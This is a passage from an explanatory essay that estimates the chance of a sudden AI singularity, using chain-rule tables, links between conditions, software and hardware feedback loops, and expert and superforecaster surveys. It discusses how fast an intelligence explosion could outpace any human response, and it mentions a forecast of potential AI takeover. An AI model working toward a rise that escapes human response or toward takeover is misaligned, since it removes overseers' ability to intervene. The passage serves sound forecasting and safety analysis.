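This is more than 200 times the figure for independent conditions, although no single condition has become more likely. The chain rule shows where the difference comes from:

| Conditions met so far | Chance of the next one | Chance of reaching this point | The same if independent |
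|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| One | 81% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 90% | 24% | 9% |
| Three | 90% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Four | 90% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Five | 90% | 18% | 0.2% |
| All six | – | 16% | 0.07% |

Once one condition has come true, there is a 90 percent chance that the world is the favourable one, so the others become likely too. Someone who still gave each of the other five a 30 percent chance would be making Silver's mistake.

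Dependence between the conditions can't raise the probability of meeting all six above 30 percent, because meeting all six can't be more likely than meeting any one of them. Dependence can also lower that probability. If meeting one condition made another impossible, the probability of meeting all six would be zero.

A single condition that stays unlikely can also cancel most of the effect. Suppose five of the conditions each have a probability of 0.9 in the favourable world, but very short rounds of improvement have a probability of only 0.1. The total is then about 0.3 × 0.9^5 × 0.1, or 1.8 percent. Links between the conditions therefore make a sudden singularity likely only if they also raise the probability of the least likely condition.

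### Which conditions are linked

Several of the conditions seem to depend on how well AI can judge research. If AI became very good at predicting the results of a large experiment from a small one, people would have less of the research left to do. The shortage of chips for experiments would matter less, so improvements could keep leading to further improvements. Each round of improvement would also be shorter, because fewer tests would need weeks of computing. If this judgement proves very hard to automate, full automation, strong feedback and short rounds all become less likely.

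Physical limits and the speed of progress are linked. Davidson and colleagues observe that higher limits give progress more time to accelerate before it reaches them, so its top speed can be higher. But this link has little effect on the combined probability, because physics almost certainly leaves enough room for a thousandfold rise, and multiplying by a probability close to 1 barely changes the result.

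Very short rounds and the absence of any effective response are also likely to occur together. A rise that takes a week leaves no time to pass a law. A law that required developers to wait 60 days before using each new model for research would, if everyone obeyed it, be an effective response and prevent very short rounds.

Other links between the conditions make them less likely to occur together. An AI that visibly takes over research may alarm people into acting, as OpenAI's early evidence about Astra helped to do in August 2026. The more obviously the early conditions are coming true, the harder governments and companies are likely to work to prevent the last one. Short rounds also make large gains less likely, because shortening a training run means giving up some capability.

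The conditions are not equally important for every outcome:

| Condition | Superintelligence eventually | Intelligence explosion | Sudden singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can grow far beyond the human level | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI does all AI research | Not needed | Nearly all of it | Needed |
| Feedback is strong enough to keep speeding progress up | Not needed | Usually needed | Needed |
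| The whole rise fits into days or weeks | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Physics leaves enough room | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Nobody can respond in time | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The table's entry for feedback is "usually" because, as Davidson and colleagues note, replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster in one step, even if progress never accelerated again.

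Only a sudden singularity requires the whole rise to happen within days or weeks and before anyone could stop it. An argument that the other four conditions are likely supports only an intelligence explosion. The probability of a sudden singularity is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the chance that it would be that short, and then by the chance that nobody could stop one that short.

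### Other routes to acceleration

The chain rule also gives too low an answer if a condition can come true in more than one way and the forecaster considers only one of them. Strong feedback is such a condition. If better software does not speed up progress enough by itself, AI could also improve the design of chips, and later the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that progress would accelerate under each combination, again leaving aside human obstacles:

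| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% |

If any one of the three loops were enough and their chances of 50, 65 and 80 percent were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 82.5 percent for the first two and 96.5 percent for all three. The actual estimates of 75 and 90 percent are lower, which makes sense only if the loops tend to succeed or fail together. That tendency raises the chance that all of them succeed and lowers the chance that at least one does.

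The extra routes are too slow for a sudden singularity, even in the fastest scenario. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip design are not enough, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, then accelerates until AI progress doubles every few months or faster. In another, a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and the hardware explosions come later. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold over some months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips.

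The slower routes would also be easier to interrupt. A software explosion could take place inside a single American company, but an explosion that needs better chips would depend on firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, power stations and factories in many more countries. The government of each additional country could notice and object. An unstoppable rise is therefore less likely on the routes where acceleration is most likely.

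The most plausible route to very short rounds is to improve a finished model instead of training a new one, because developers can test some of these changes within a day. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that some of these improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30, which is a large gain for so little work but well short of a thousandfold.

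### What researchers and forecasters expect

A different approach is to ask people for the probability of the whole event, without dividing it into stages. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say what would happen next. The median answers were:

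| Event | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become vastly better or vastly cheaper than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

A rise within weeks is also a rise within two years, so the typical researcher's probability for a sudden rise should be at most 10 percent. It is probably much lower, because two years is much longer than a few weeks and the question also counted machines that were merely much cheaper.

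Another group judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent thought the chances were about even, and 47 percent thought it was unlikely to be correct.

Such answers depend on how the question is worded. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, a rate it considers typical or high for such a survey. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts recommends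 treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller survey, using conditional questions to find out where people disagree. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

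The two groups nearly agreed when they supposed that AI was already better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Their median probabilities for the threefold speed-up were then 20.5 and 18 percent.

The superforecasters and the specialists remained far apart on what would follow. For each extreme event they were asked about, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the specialists' was above 18 percent. Both groups gave higher figures when they supposed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The specialists mostly took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world quickly, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to slow the change. The figures are tentative because there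 were only 18 participants, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how the world would respond rather than about AI research.

The newest large survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers both the arrival of AGI and its effects. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's definition, AGI had to outperform 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

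Panel members also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of ten levels. The top level is for changes as great as the rise of humans, which Vinge compared to the Singularity. On average, experts gave that level an 11 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Both groups thought an effect like that of electricity was most likely, at about 35 percent. The 11 percent includes every path to a top-level change by 2040, and most of those paths would take far longer than a few weeks.

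Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the median expert does. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve afterwards, since test scores can exceed forecasts without any change in how long it takes to train a model.

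Some specialists have since moved much further than the surveys. Lifland and colleagues all changed their forecasts after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. They now think that an AI good enough at research to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most optimistic of them had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes similar changes of mind, including that of Christiano, who now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but notes that many sceptics remain.

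These forecasts are mostly about how soon an intelligence explosion will begin. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of how long it would last, in which superintelligence is about a year away if software alone can drive an explosion. People who expect the explosion to start in 2027 can therefore still expect it to take months.
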